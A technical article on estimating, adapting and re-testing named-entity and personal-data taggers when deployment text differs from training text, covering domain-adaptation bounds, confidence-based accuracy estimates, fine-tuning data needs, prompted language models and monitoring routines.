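$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

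Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the model's error rate on the target text and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ its error rate on the source, which an in-domain test estimates.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ measures how much the source and target text differ in ways that could affect a model in $\mathcal H$. Any two models in $\mathcal H$ disagree on some share of the source text and some share of the target text. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares, over all pairs of models. It requires no gold labels because it depends only on how often the models disagree with each other.

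The last term is the lowest total error that any single model in the set could reach on both domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint model, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

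One of the two error rates that make up $\lambda$ is on the target, so nobody can measure $\lambda$ without target labels. It can be large even when the texts look identical. Suppose the benchmark's rules count staff names as items and the hospital's rules don't. With identical text the divergence is zero, but any model will get every staff name wrong in one domain or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least the share of tokens that are staff names. Ben-David and colleagues expect $\lambda$ to be small where adaptation makes sense, but that expectation fails when the labelling rules change.

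The bound is also too loose to predict a score. A classifier trained to tell source text from target text gives an estimate of the divergence. If the best classifier of the right kind mislabels 10% of each, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. For a tagger with 3% error on the source, the bound is then 83% plus $\lambda$. Working from samples adds another term:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

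where $d$ measures how flexible the set of models is, $m'$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With $d$ = 1,000, $m'$ = 100,000 and $\delta$ = 0.05, this term alone is about 1.98, although no error rate can exceed 1.

### The same unlabelled text, two error rates

A small example shows why some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose half the words in a labelled source sample are names. Writers capitalise 90% of the names and 30% of the other words, and a crude tagger marks every capitalised word as a name. Its recall is 90% and its error rate 20%. In the new text, only 36% of words have a capital, down from 60%. Two explanations fit this equally well:

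| Assumption | Names in the new text | Error rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: names are rarer, and writers capitalise as before | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| Covariate shift: capitals are rarer, and a capitalised word is as likely to be a name as before | 35% | 17% | 77% |

The tagger has become either worse or better overall, and it is impossible to tell which from unlabelled text, however much there is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this more generally in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without restrictions on the model, its target accuracy can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the distribution of correct labels for each target input. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

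In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) make a weaker assumption than some other methods do. They allow the labels and a few features to change together, provided that the distribution of the remaining features, given those, stays the same. On datasets with natural shifts, their method reduced the error of the estimate by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. Their motivating example is customer records, where one of the changing features might be the customer's state. The few changed features are harder to identify in running text, such as when a hospital's notes replace newspaper articles.

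### Extrapolating from benchmark scores

The simplest estimate starts from the benchmark score and assumes that better models stay better. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 trained models. For many pairs of datasets, accuracy on the new data rose almost in a straight line with in-domain accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T)\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S)$$

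The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where plain percentages bunch together. If $a=-0.6$ and $b=1$, a model with 95% accuracy in its own domain would reach about 85% on the new data. A model with 90% would reach about 75%, so the two models would keep the same ranking.

The fit was close for remade versions of well-known image benchmarks, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNet. For satellite images from later years, $R^2$ was 0.984. For photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, it was 0.881 among models pre-trained on other images and 0.536 among models trained from scratch. These two groups of models followed different lines.

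The pattern did not hold on slides of breast tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on hospitals in the training data had anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accuracy on a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse elsewhere.

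Miller and colleagues tested only image datasets, although they cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern on a question-answering benchmark. The evidence on taggers is less reassuring. ELMo beat BERT-large on the 1996 news in CoNLL-2003 but not on news from 2020, and BERT beat the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on company filings but not on financial news.

Even if the line fits perfectly, estimating accuracy in a new domain requires $a$ and $b$, and fitting them directly takes labelled target text and several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids the labels by using how often pairs of models agree, which can be measured on unlabelled text. This helps only if agreement and accuracy follow the same line, and models that make the same mistakes will agree while both are wrong. A team that already has a labelled sample from deployment can make better use of the line by scoring several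 old taggers on the sample, then judging roughly where a new one should fall.

### Measuring the distance between domains

Another approach is to measure how far the new text is from the training text and assume that accuracy falls with distance. One common measure compares word frequencies. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word distributions of the two domains and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

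$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

It is 0 when every word is equally common in both and 1 when they share no words.

Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, compared 12 such measures. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one domain at a time and tested it on the others, using eight domains for part-of-speech tagging and eight for names. They then calculated how closely each measure tracked the fall in performance. The table gives the correlations for six of them:

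| Measure | What it compares | Part-of-speech tagging | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | How well a classifier separates the domains | 0.477 | 0.426 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 |
| Vocabulary overlap | Shared words | −0.437 | −0.457 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (rational quadratic kernel) | DistilBERT's representations of sentences | 0.248 | 0.495 |
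| CORAL | How features of those representations vary together | 0.349 | 0.484 |
| Cosine distance | The angle between representations | 0.018 | 0.223 |

The correlation for vocabulary overlap is negative because more overlap goes with a smaller fall. Counting words worked about as well as comparing a neural network's representations. But even the highest linear correlation for either task, 0.495, explains only about a quarter of the variation in the falls.

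Some of the remainder may come from differences in labelling rules. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues assumed that the correct labels for a given text did not change between domains, but their named-entity data came from CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes and a Twitter corpus, which were annotated separately. The datasets also represented domains poorly. When the researchers grouped sentences by similarity, many were closer to another dataset than to their own.

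A correlation still has to become a prediction. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, did this by fitting a line. They measured how much accuracy a model lost on domains with labels, fitted those losses against a measure of distance, and used the line to predict the loss on a domain whose labels they had set aside. They tried this on eight domains for part-of-speech tagging and 23 for the sentiment of reviews. The table gives the errors of the predictions, in percentage points:

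| Basis of the prediction | Tagging, average error | Tagging, largest error | Sentiment, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the other domains | 1.06 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Classifier separating the raw texts | 1.24 | 1.70 | 2.51 |
| Classifier separating the model's representations | 0.89 | 0.99 | 2.15 |
| Fall in the model's average confidence | 0.89 | 1.75 | 2.85 |
| Reverse classification | 1.08 | 1.58 | 2.88 |

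Reverse classification trains a second model on the first model's output for the target text, then tests the second model on labelled source text.

The best method had an error of 0.89 points, only 0.17 points lower than the 1.06 from predicting the average loss every time. Elsahar and Gallé write that all their measures beat this baseline, but their figures for tagging show three of the six doing worse. The gains on sentiment were much larger, so the idea has some merit, but it has not yet shown much benefit for tagging, at least among English domains with fairly similar losses.

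Distance can also reflect something that has no effect on the task. In another test, Elsahar and Gallé added a marker to the start of every review showing whether it came from the source or the target. The marker was unrelated to sentiment, but it made the domains very easy to tell apart. Predictions from the text classifier became no better than the constant guess, while those from confidence were largely unaffected. A hospital's letterhead could have the same effect as the marker. More distant text can even be easier to tag. The Iraqi texts in Konooz were the furthest from standard Arabic but easier than average for one tagger.

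### Average thresholded confidence

A tagger's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. If these probabilities were calibrated, 90% of the labels with 90% confidence would be correct, and the average confidence on new text would equal the accuracy. Developers can improve calibration on source text with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They choose the constant using source text, so it may not suit the target text.

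Garg and colleagues designed average thresholded confidence to rely less on calibration. It has two steps. Let $s(x)$ be the confidence for input $x$, or another score that rises with certainty. The first step uses labelled source text that the model did not train on, and finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of inputs below it equals the error rate:

$$\Pr_{x\sim S}\big[s(x)<t\big]=\varepsilon_S(f)$$

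The estimated error on the target is then the share of unlabelled inputs below the same threshold:

$$\hat\varepsilon_T(f)=\Pr_{x\sim T}\big[s(x)<t\big]$$

Take ten tokens from each domain, sorted by confidence:

| Text | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 |
| Target | 0.99, 0.96, 0.94, 0.90, 0.81, 0.74, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52 |

Suppose the tagger labels eight of the ten source tokens correctly. The threshold must then leave two source tokens below it, so 0.75 works. Five of the ten target tokens are below 0.75, which gives an estimated accuracy of 50%. Using the average confidence on the target tokens as the estimate would give 78%. A third method starts with the source accuracy of 80% and subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target (0.862 to 0.784), which gives 72%. The estimates for the same ten target tokens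 therefore differ by up to 28 points.

The method matches only the number of source tokens below the threshold to the number of errors, so the two tokens below it don't have to be the two that the tagger got wrong. It works only when the link between confidence and overall accuracy also holds in the target text.

In tests by Garg and colleagues, the method was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. Only two of their datasets were text, and both required one label for a whole text. The estimates were off by about 1.6 points on product reviews by people who had written none of the training reviews, and by about 7 points on online comments that the model had to classify as toxic or not. Their closest test to tagging unseen names used images of familiar categories that contained new kinds of animal or object. The method did worse there, with average errors of 7 to 18 points even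 after temperature scaling.

Later work has tried to rely less on the model's own confidence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compare the model's answers with a blend of its own predictions and those of a large general-purpose model. Their estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, against 6.7 for the best existing method, but the error rose to 7.3 when they used a different general-purpose model. These tests again covered only images.

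### Calibration and abstention on filings, news and tweets

Zheng and colleagues recently studied names rather than whole texts. They measured accuracy and also tested how well confidence separated correct detections from wrong ones after a change of domain. For this they used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct detection has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than random guessing at telling them apart.

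| Model and source of confidence | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, label probabilities | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen, probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, probability of the name alone | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, agreement among five sampled outputs | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The Qwen figures are for a version with half a billion parameters. The probability of the whole output was its best signal on filings but the worst of the three on tweets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen's fixed answer format keeps this probability high even when the name in the answer is wrong, because the model predicts the format's brackets and quotation marks with near certainty on any text.

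They also measured calibration, by sorting detections into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct detections:

$$ECE=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{correct}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. BERT's calibration error was 0.102 on filings, 0.071 on news and 0.074 on tweets, so it did not get worse, although BERT had become much less able to tell its good detections from its bad ones. (With about 300 sentences per test, these figures are unstable.)

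The gap between a model's average confidence and its precision is never larger than its calibration error. BERT's average confidence on tweets was therefore within about seven points of its actual precision, 35%, which makes it a useful estimate when there are no labels. But BERT's recall on tweets was only 18%, and its confidence in the names it detected can't be used to estimate how many it missed.

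Agreement among Qwen's five outputs was much better calibrated than its probability for the name, with a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.12 compared with 0.36 to 0.41. On news and tweets, however, accuracy dropped in the bin with the highest agreement, which is the one an organisation would most want to accept without review.

Selective prediction uses confidence to decide which outputs to accept and which to send to a person. Coverage is the share accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. On filings, Qwen made labelling errors in 34.3% of all sentences, but in fewer than 2% of the 40% with the highest confidence. On news, risk fell from 58.8% to between 15 and 25%, but only at low coverage. About 95% of the tweets had labelling errors, and a usefully large set of good ones could not be found with any of the confidence signals.

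The result on filings is also less impressive than it looks, because a sentence without names counts as correct if the model outputs nothing. Qwen found about 102 of the 295 names and got about 196 of the 299 sentences right, so at least 94 of the correct sentences must have contained no names.

Abstention did help with one kind of error, names that Qwen made up and that appear nowhere in the text. These tended to have low confidence, and on tweets 67% of them were in the lowest third. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking for a severe change of domain first, using confidence thresholds only on text that passes, and sending the rest to people. They have not built or tested the check for domain change.

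### Confident misses on rare items

When a tagger misses a name, it often labels the name O with high confidence, just as it does ordinary words. Average thresholded confidence then counts the miss as a correct answer. A filter that sends only low-confidence labels to a reviewer will also skip it.

It is possible to estimate recall from a model's probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ belongs to a name, and $M$ is the set of tokens the tagger marks, the estimate is

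$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}p_i}{\sum_{i}p_i}$$

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 100 are one-word names. The tagger marks 60 tokens with an average probability of 0.95, and 57 of them are names, so its confidence in what it marks is perfectly calibrated. It gives each of the 43 names it missed a probability of 0.01, and the other 9,897 tokens an average of 0.0005. The estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{57}{57+0.43+4.95}\approx 91\%,$$

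while the true recall is 57%.

A tiny calibration error causes this. The tagger's probabilities imply that 0.05% of the unmarked tokens are names, but the true share is 0.43%. A check over all tokens would find a gap of less than 0.4 percentage points, so the tagger would probably pass as well calibrated. The recall estimate is still off by 34 points, because names are so rare that the few dozen the tagger confidently missed make up almost half of them.

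The rarity of names causes the same trouble for the other methods. An estimate of token accuracy that is within one percentage point may be off by 100 tokens here, which is as many as there are names. Predicting recall directly from the distance between domains avoids that problem, but the prediction would have to be based on domains where the tagger missed similar names for similar reasons. Comparing the output with a second tagger's can reveal some of the names that the first confidently missed, but not those that both miss.

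### Deciding where to label first

These methods are more useful for planning a test than for replacing one. A team with unlabelled notes from six wards, for example, can compare each ward's vocabulary with the training text, measure how far the tagger's confidence has fallen, and count disagreements with a second tagger. If one ward stands out on all three measures, annotators should start there. If only the domain classifier separates that ward from the training text, someone should check whether the classifier is relying on a letterhead or another feature unrelated to names.

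The wards that look safe still need some labels, because there is no warning when the model misses something with high confidence. The team can sample these wards more lightly and weight the results to correct for it. If the team has labelled text from two or three other sources, it can also hide those labels, estimate accuracy with its chosen method and compare the estimates with the measured accuracy. A good result on those sources may not hold on the wards.

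A buyer who is given a recall figure for deployment text should ask how many true items people labelled in that text. If they labelled none, the figure can help in deciding what to label next, but it cannot establish that the tagger is safe to use.

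## Adapting the model and re-testing it over time

When a labelled test shows that a tagger misses too many items, the misses are the best guide to choosing a remedy. A team can move the threshold, add rules, retrain the model, replace it with a prompted language model, have people check the output, or stop using the tagger on some kinds of text. Whoever chooses the remedy should read only the misses in the development part of the sample.

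### Thresholds and rules

Changing the threshold is the easiest remedy because it requires no retraining. It can recover missed items that the model gave a fairly high probability, but not those it gave a probability near zero. In Hsu and Berlin's tests, allowing more false alarms raised their own detector's recall on tax numbers above 90% but left NVIDIA's below 70%. An organisation that needs 90% recall on tax numbers could get it from Hsu and Berlin's detector by changing the threshold, but would have to retrain or replace NVIDIA's.

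The setting that scores best on a development sample does so partly by luck. To account for this, Graehl resampled the development documents 10,000 times, kept the settings whose F1 was not reliably below the best, and took the middle of that range. The same procedure works with expected cost in place of F1.

Rules suit items with a fixed format. Presidio's pattern for social security numbers found every one of them in Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy text. Meldau and colleagues tried handwritten rules for names, but these wrongly masked about 160 words for each extra name token they found. How well even a simple rule works can depend on the kind of text. Graehl tested one that moved the ends of detected spans to the nearest English word boundary. On one development set, it raised exact F1 from 78.0% to 84.7%, close to the 85.2% achieved by a small model trained to adjust boundaries. On another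 set, the rule reached 84.9% and the trained model 88.0%. The rule correctly dropped full stops after dates, but it also cut short names and identifiers that contain punctuation.

### How many labelled examples fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning can teach a model unfamiliar names or a different labelling rule. Most of the cost is in labelling the text. Once the labelled text exists, Graehl estimates that training a tagger for 35 languages takes about 2.3 hours on one GPU, which costs roughly $5 to rent.

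Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured how many labels a team might need. Uppala ran Privacy Filter without fine-tuning on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages, then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual encoder, on growing numbers of examples from some of them. The table gives span F1:

| Test text | Privacy Filter, no fine-tuning | XLM-RoBERTa, 100 examples | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
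| AI4Privacy (synthetic personal data) | 0.855 | 0.634 | 0.888 | 0.919 | 0.961 |
| Gretel (synthetic financial documents, English) | 0.554 | 0.288 | 0.676 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Kiji (customer support, French) | 0.620 | 0.756 | 0.870 | 0.876 | not reported |
| Kiji (customer support, German) | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.893 | not reported |
| Kiji (customer support, Spanish) | 0.645 | 0.760 | 0.849 | 0.863 | not reported |
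| SPY (medical consultations) | 0.464 | 0.358 | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.477 |

Uppala concludes that XLM-RoBERTa overtakes Privacy Filter at about 500 examples on English synthetic data, 100 on French, German and Spanish customer support text, and 1,000 on medical text.

These thresholds are rough, and the scoring favoured XLM-RoBERTa. Its spans counted as correct if they overlapped the gold span at all, while Privacy Filter's had to match it exactly. If both were scored by the same rule, XLM-RoBERTa would probably need more examples, and its lead of 0.009 on the medical text could disappear. On the other hand, Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa for only three passes over the data in batches of 16, so it received 21 updates with 100 examples and 189 with 1,000. More passes over the small training sets might have lowered the thresholds. Uppala didn't fine-tune Privacy Filter, so the results also don't show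 which model is better to fine-tune.

With 100 examples on AI4Privacy, XLM-RoBERTa's F1 was 0.634 when it only had to learn whether a token was personal data, and 0.360 when it had to learn 17 types. With 500 examples, the gap was only two points. Some of the difference may come from stricter scoring, if the types had to be right. A team that masks everything in the same way can start with a single label, but one that wants a lower threshold for names than for dates needs the types and more examples.

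Adding more labelled data eventually brings little improvement. When Graehl doubled a training set from about 11,700 to 23,200 passages, exact F1 rose by 1.7 points. Doubling it again added 0.25 points, which could be chance. A small correction to a known fault can help more. The family name came first in only 3.7% of cases in Graehl's translated training data, compared with 87.8% in the Korean test text, and the tagger labelled 65 of 79 Korean surnames as given names. The training data also lacked the usual Korean date format, which accounted for 85% of the test dates. Correcting the dates raised F1 on Korean by 4.4 to 7.5 points across three training runs.

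Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. When Graehl fine-tuned GLiNER2, a successor to GLiNER, its F1 on human-labelled text rose from 57% to 67% after 600 updates, then fell to 41% after 2,000. Each training example had listed the types present in the passage before the absent ones, so the model had learned to favour whatever type came first. Shuffling the list prevented the drop. Graehl noticed the problem by scoring saved versions of the model during training, which any team can do with its development text.

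### The 0.477 on SPY

XLM-RoBERTa's score on SPY barely changed when the training set grew from 1,000 examples to all 3,592. Yet OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% for its own model after fine-tuning on a tenth of SPY's training data. The two results use different metrics, labels and models, but none of these differences convincingly explains the gap.

OpenAI's score counts tokens, while Uppala's counts spans. Before fine-tuning, Privacy Filter had a token F1 of 0.545 on SPY in de Bourcy and colleagues' test, and an exact span F1 of 0.464 on medical texts and 0.453 on legal texts in Uppala's. The change of metric and test text therefore lowered the score by about nine points, compared with a gap of 48 points after fine-tuning. The looser matching rule and having only one type to learn should also have helped XLM-RoBERTa. OpenAI's figure is a validation score from the best training epoch, which may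 make it too high, but hardly by tens of points.

Privacy Filter had also already learned to find personal data, so it needed fewer examples. But XLM-RoBERTa reached 0.961 on AI4Privacy, so it can learn to find personal data too. It may have failed to learn SPY's rule that only the author's details count. Before fine-tuning, Privacy Filter had a precision of 0.32 on the medical texts. A model with that precision that found 95% of the author's details would have an F1 of about 0.48. Even so, it would be odd for XLM-RoBERTa to miss the rule after thousands of texts if Privacy Filter could learn it from a small share of the data.

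A fault in preparing the data is at least as likely. XLM-RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so if long consultations were truncated, it would miss everything after the cut. Labels can also shift when software converts them from characters to tokens. Uppala gives only the F1 of the fine-tuned model, so it isn't clear whether the low score comes from precision or recall. Scoring XLM-RoBERTa on its own training texts would be a quick check. A score near 0.48 there would point to a fault in the preparation, while a high score would mean that the model had memorised the examples without learning the rule. A fair comparison would fine-tune both models on the same split and score them the same way. Until someone does this, 1,000 examples is a poor basis for planning a medical project.

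### Using unlabelled text

Continued pre-training teaches a model the vocabulary of a new domain by having it predict hidden words in unlabelled text. The gains vary greatly. In Liu and Ritter's experiments, training on recent news raised ELMo's F1 on 2020 articles by 3.7 points but barely raised RoBERTa's. *Named Entity Recognition in Twitter* (Ushio, Neves and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from newer text in a comparison of RoBERTa versions trained on tweets up to 2019, 2020 and 2021. Their F1 scores on tweets from September 2020 to August 2021 were 64.3, 62.9 and 64.2.

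Graehl mixed hidden-word prediction into the training of a tagger and compared this with training on labels alone. None of the mixtures gave a clear gain, and when 15% of the examples were hidden-word examples, each update took about 41% longer. Graehl considers the method most attractive where labels in the new domain are expensive. It is probably worth trying on text full of unfamiliar terms, such as a specialist clinic's notes, but only alongside a test on labelled text.

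A team can also run the tagger on unlabelled text and retrain it on its own output. Ushio and colleagues tried this with about 88,000 recent tweets, and F1 on later tweets fell from 64.8 to between 64.2 and 64.5. When the model had mislabelled a name, it usually gave that name the same wrong label in other tweets, so retraining repeated the mistake. They note that the method had helped in an earlier experiment on other tweets.

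### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model needs no training for the task, since the user describes in a prompt what to mark. Uppala asked GPT-4o to list all personal data in six English test sets. GPT-4o scored higher than the unadapted Privacy Filter on medical text (0.702 to 0.464), legal text (0.587 to 0.453) and, narrowly, financial documents. It scored lower on the other three, with the largest gap on AI4Privacy (0.543 to 0.855), where Uppala suspects it got the exact boundaries wrong.

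Most of GPT-4o's lead in F1 over Privacy Filter on the medical text comes from higher precision, although Uppala emphasises its recall, which was 0.949 compared with 0.818. GPT-4o's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.56, compared with 0.32 for Privacy Filter. With its own recall but Privacy Filter's precision, GPT-4o would have had an F1 of 0.48.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results, whether good or bad, are not a good guide to newer models. In REDACT, the 2026 benchmark by Vats and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found clearly more of the most sensitive items than Privacy Filter. That is reasonable evidence for trying a large hosted model when the categories are unusual or depend on context.

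The case is weaker for models that an organisation can run on its own machines. Graehl compared three prompted open-weight models from 2026 with a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa tagger on 659 passages in 35 languages. F1 is calculated over characters, and the fallback column shows the result when the tagger handles passages where the language model's output was invalid.

| Model | Invalid outputs | F1 | F1 with fallback | Tokens labelled per second |
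|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 5.0% | 83.8 | 86.4 | 2 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 6.2% | 84.0 | 90.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 8.2% | 76.0 | 87.0 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned tagger | none | 91.5 | not needed | 2,744 |

Much of the larger Gemma's deficit came from outputs that broke the required format, such as names that did not match the text. With the fallback, it was only 1.4 points behind the tagger, and the test favoured the tagger by at least that much. Graehl had used the same passages to choose between versions of the tagger, and GPT-5.6 models had labelled both these passages and much of the tagger's training data. Graehl also gave the language models different prompts and numbers of retries. The results therefore don't show that a fine-tuned tagger is more accurate than the best local model with a reliable output format.

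The difference in speed is much harder to explain away. At these rates, the tagger would label a million tokens in about six minutes, Qwen in 18.5 hours and the larger Gemma in more than four and a half days. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Graehl gave the tagger documents in batches but sent prompts one at a time, and ran the tagger and the prompted models on different GPUs. Batching the prompts would speed up the prompted models, though probably not by a factor of hundreds. The difference in speed may not matter for a few hundred letters a day, but it rules out these models for a company that has to process millions of messages.

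A language model may be more useful for labelling training text than for daily tagging. Graehl puts the cost of labelling about 50,000 more passages at $53, at September 2026 prices. However, the provider of a hosted model receives the text, which many hospitals could not allow. Local models avoid this, but Graehl found their labels clearly weaker. People should still label the test set. If a language model labelled it, a tagger that had learned that model's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them.

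### Human review and limits on use

de Bourcy and colleagues advise users to keep human review for sensitive work and to treat Privacy Filter as one layer of protection among several. How much review adds depends on which documents people see. If $R$ is the tagger's recall, $s$ the share of its misses that are in the documents sent for review, and $c$ the share of those that reviewers catch, then

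$$R_{\text{total}}=R+(1-R)\,s\,c$$

If a model's recall is 90% and reviewers catch 80% of the misses they see, recall rises to 98% when they read every document. If they read only the documents with low-confidence labels, and these contain half the misses, it rises to 94%. A team can measure $s$, the share of misses that reviewers see, by counting how many misses in its labelled sample the selection rule would have sent to a person. It also has to measure $c$, the share of those misses that reviewers catch, because Berzak and colleagues found that reviewers who see a tagger's output tend to accept it.

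For some text, it is sensible not to use the tagger. On MultiCoNER, a benchmark of names in 12 languages, Uppala found that Privacy Filter's F1 for people was 0.397 in English, 0.038 in Persian and 0.027 in Ukrainian. The scores may be low partly because Privacy Filter aims to mark private people and the benchmark's encyclopaedic text probably names many public ones, but that can't easily explain a tenfold difference between languages. An office that receives letters in Ukrainian should have people redact them until it has tested a better tool.

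This kind of limit is easy to enforce when software can recognise the excluded text by its language, sender or form number, but much harder when the problem is an unfamiliar style.

### How quickly taggers go out of date

A tagger that passes its test may get worse as people start writing about new names and subjects. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2020), in *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition*, studied this with 12,000 tweets, 2,000 from each year from 2014 to 2019. They trained the same model on one year at a time and tested each version on tweets from 2019. F1 rose as the training year got closer to 2019, with one small exception. Some of this rise may be due to the number of labelled names, since the 2018 tweets contain 1,460 and the 2014 tweets 1,175.

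They also point out that the usual random split hides the problem, because when training and test tweets come from the same months, the model has already seen many of the people and events in the test set. A team with a year of labelled letters should therefore train on the earlier months and test on the most recent ones.

Ushio and colleagues found much smaller losses over a single year. They labelled 11,382 tweets with seven types of name, trained nine models on tweets from September 2019 to August 2020, and tested them on tweets from the following year. The best model, RoBERTa-large, scored 65.7 on held-out tweets from the first year and 64.8 on tweets from the second. When scored on finding names regardless of type, all nine models did better on the second year, so someone who masks every name alike would have seen no decline.

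Test sets can differ in difficulty, so Ushio and colleagues also retrained the models on the same number of tweets, drawn from both years. F1 on the later tweets changed by −1.0 to +1.8 points, averaging +0.6. Three of the nine models did worse, and each result comes from one training run, so a year's drift is barely distinguishable from noise in this experiment. Even so, RoBERTa-large scored 64.0 after training on only 2,495 tweets from the second year, nearly as much as with 4,616 from the first. It scored 66.0 after training on the older tweets and then the newer ones.

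Liu and Ritter found that some models lost up to 18 points over 24 years of Reuters news, while others lost none. These studies don't support a fixed retraining schedule. The language of news and tweets also changes gradually, whereas a hospital's text can change overnight when the hospital introduces a new form.

### A routine for re-testing

Regular tests need two kinds of labelled text, because a score can change when the text changes or when the software does. A fresh random sample of recent documents shows how accurate the tagger is now, and a fixed set of older documents shows whether a new version has broken something that used to work.

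If the score on the fresh sample falls while the score on the fixed set stays the same, the incoming text has probably changed, but the annotators may have become stricter. Mixing a few documents from earlier rounds into each new batch, without telling the annotators which they are, will show whether this has happened. If the score on the fixed set falls, the cause must be in the model, its settings or the software that prepares the text.

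On the fixed set, the team should compare versions item by item. Suppose it contains 1,000 names, of which the old version finds 950 and the new one 955. The new version might have found 25 names that the old one missed, and missed 20 that the old one found. With $b$ and $c$ for these two counts, a standard test gives

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{25-20}{\sqrt{45}}\approx 0.75,$$

far below the 1.96 needed to call the improvement real. Someone should read the 20 new misses before the switch, since they may all be surnames from one community.

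Comparing two fresh samples takes more labels, because they contain different items. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each sample needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent true items. A fall from 95% to 90% takes 432 items in each sample, and a fall from 95% to 93% takes 2,207. Real samples have to be larger, because names in the same document are not independent. A team that can't afford this should at least work out how large a fall its test could miss.

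Quarterly samples are a reasonable start for text that changes often, and the team can test less frequently if several rounds show no change. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Twelve tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing has changed, so it makes sense to check a significant result on a second labelled sample before retraining.

Some events call for an extra test straight away:

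- a new version of the model, the decoder settings or the software that extracts the text
- an update to a hosted language model by its provider
- a new source of documents, such as another hospital, language or form
- a change in what the organisation has to hide
- a complaint about a name left visible
- a sudden change in the share of unseen words or in the number of detections per document

Measuring how often a tagger finds each type of entity needs no labels, so software can do it every day. If a tagger used to find phone numbers in 4% of letters and now finds them in 1%, either fewer people are giving their numbers or the tagger is missing more of them. A steady rate is weaker evidence, because new misses and new false alarms can cancel out.

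The test set used to decide whether a version goes into use must not be used for any earlier decision. If a team tested ten versions, each with a true recall of 95%, on the same 457 names and kept the best, the winner's measured recall would be about 1.6 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. The bias is smaller in practice because the versions share many mistakes, but it grows with every further attempt. A single good result can also be misleading. Graehl found that a change to the model's output layer raised validation F1 by 1.6 points, then lowered it by 0.3 when repeated. A high score on familiar development text doesn't guarantee accuracy on new text either, as the results from Graehl's earlier tagger on new court judgments show.

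Once developers have read the misses in a locked test set, they can no longer use it for a final test. They can move it to the development data, add some of its documents to the fixed set, and use the next random sample as the new locked test set. They then use each round of labelling twice, and the final score always comes from documents that nobody has used to improve the tagger.
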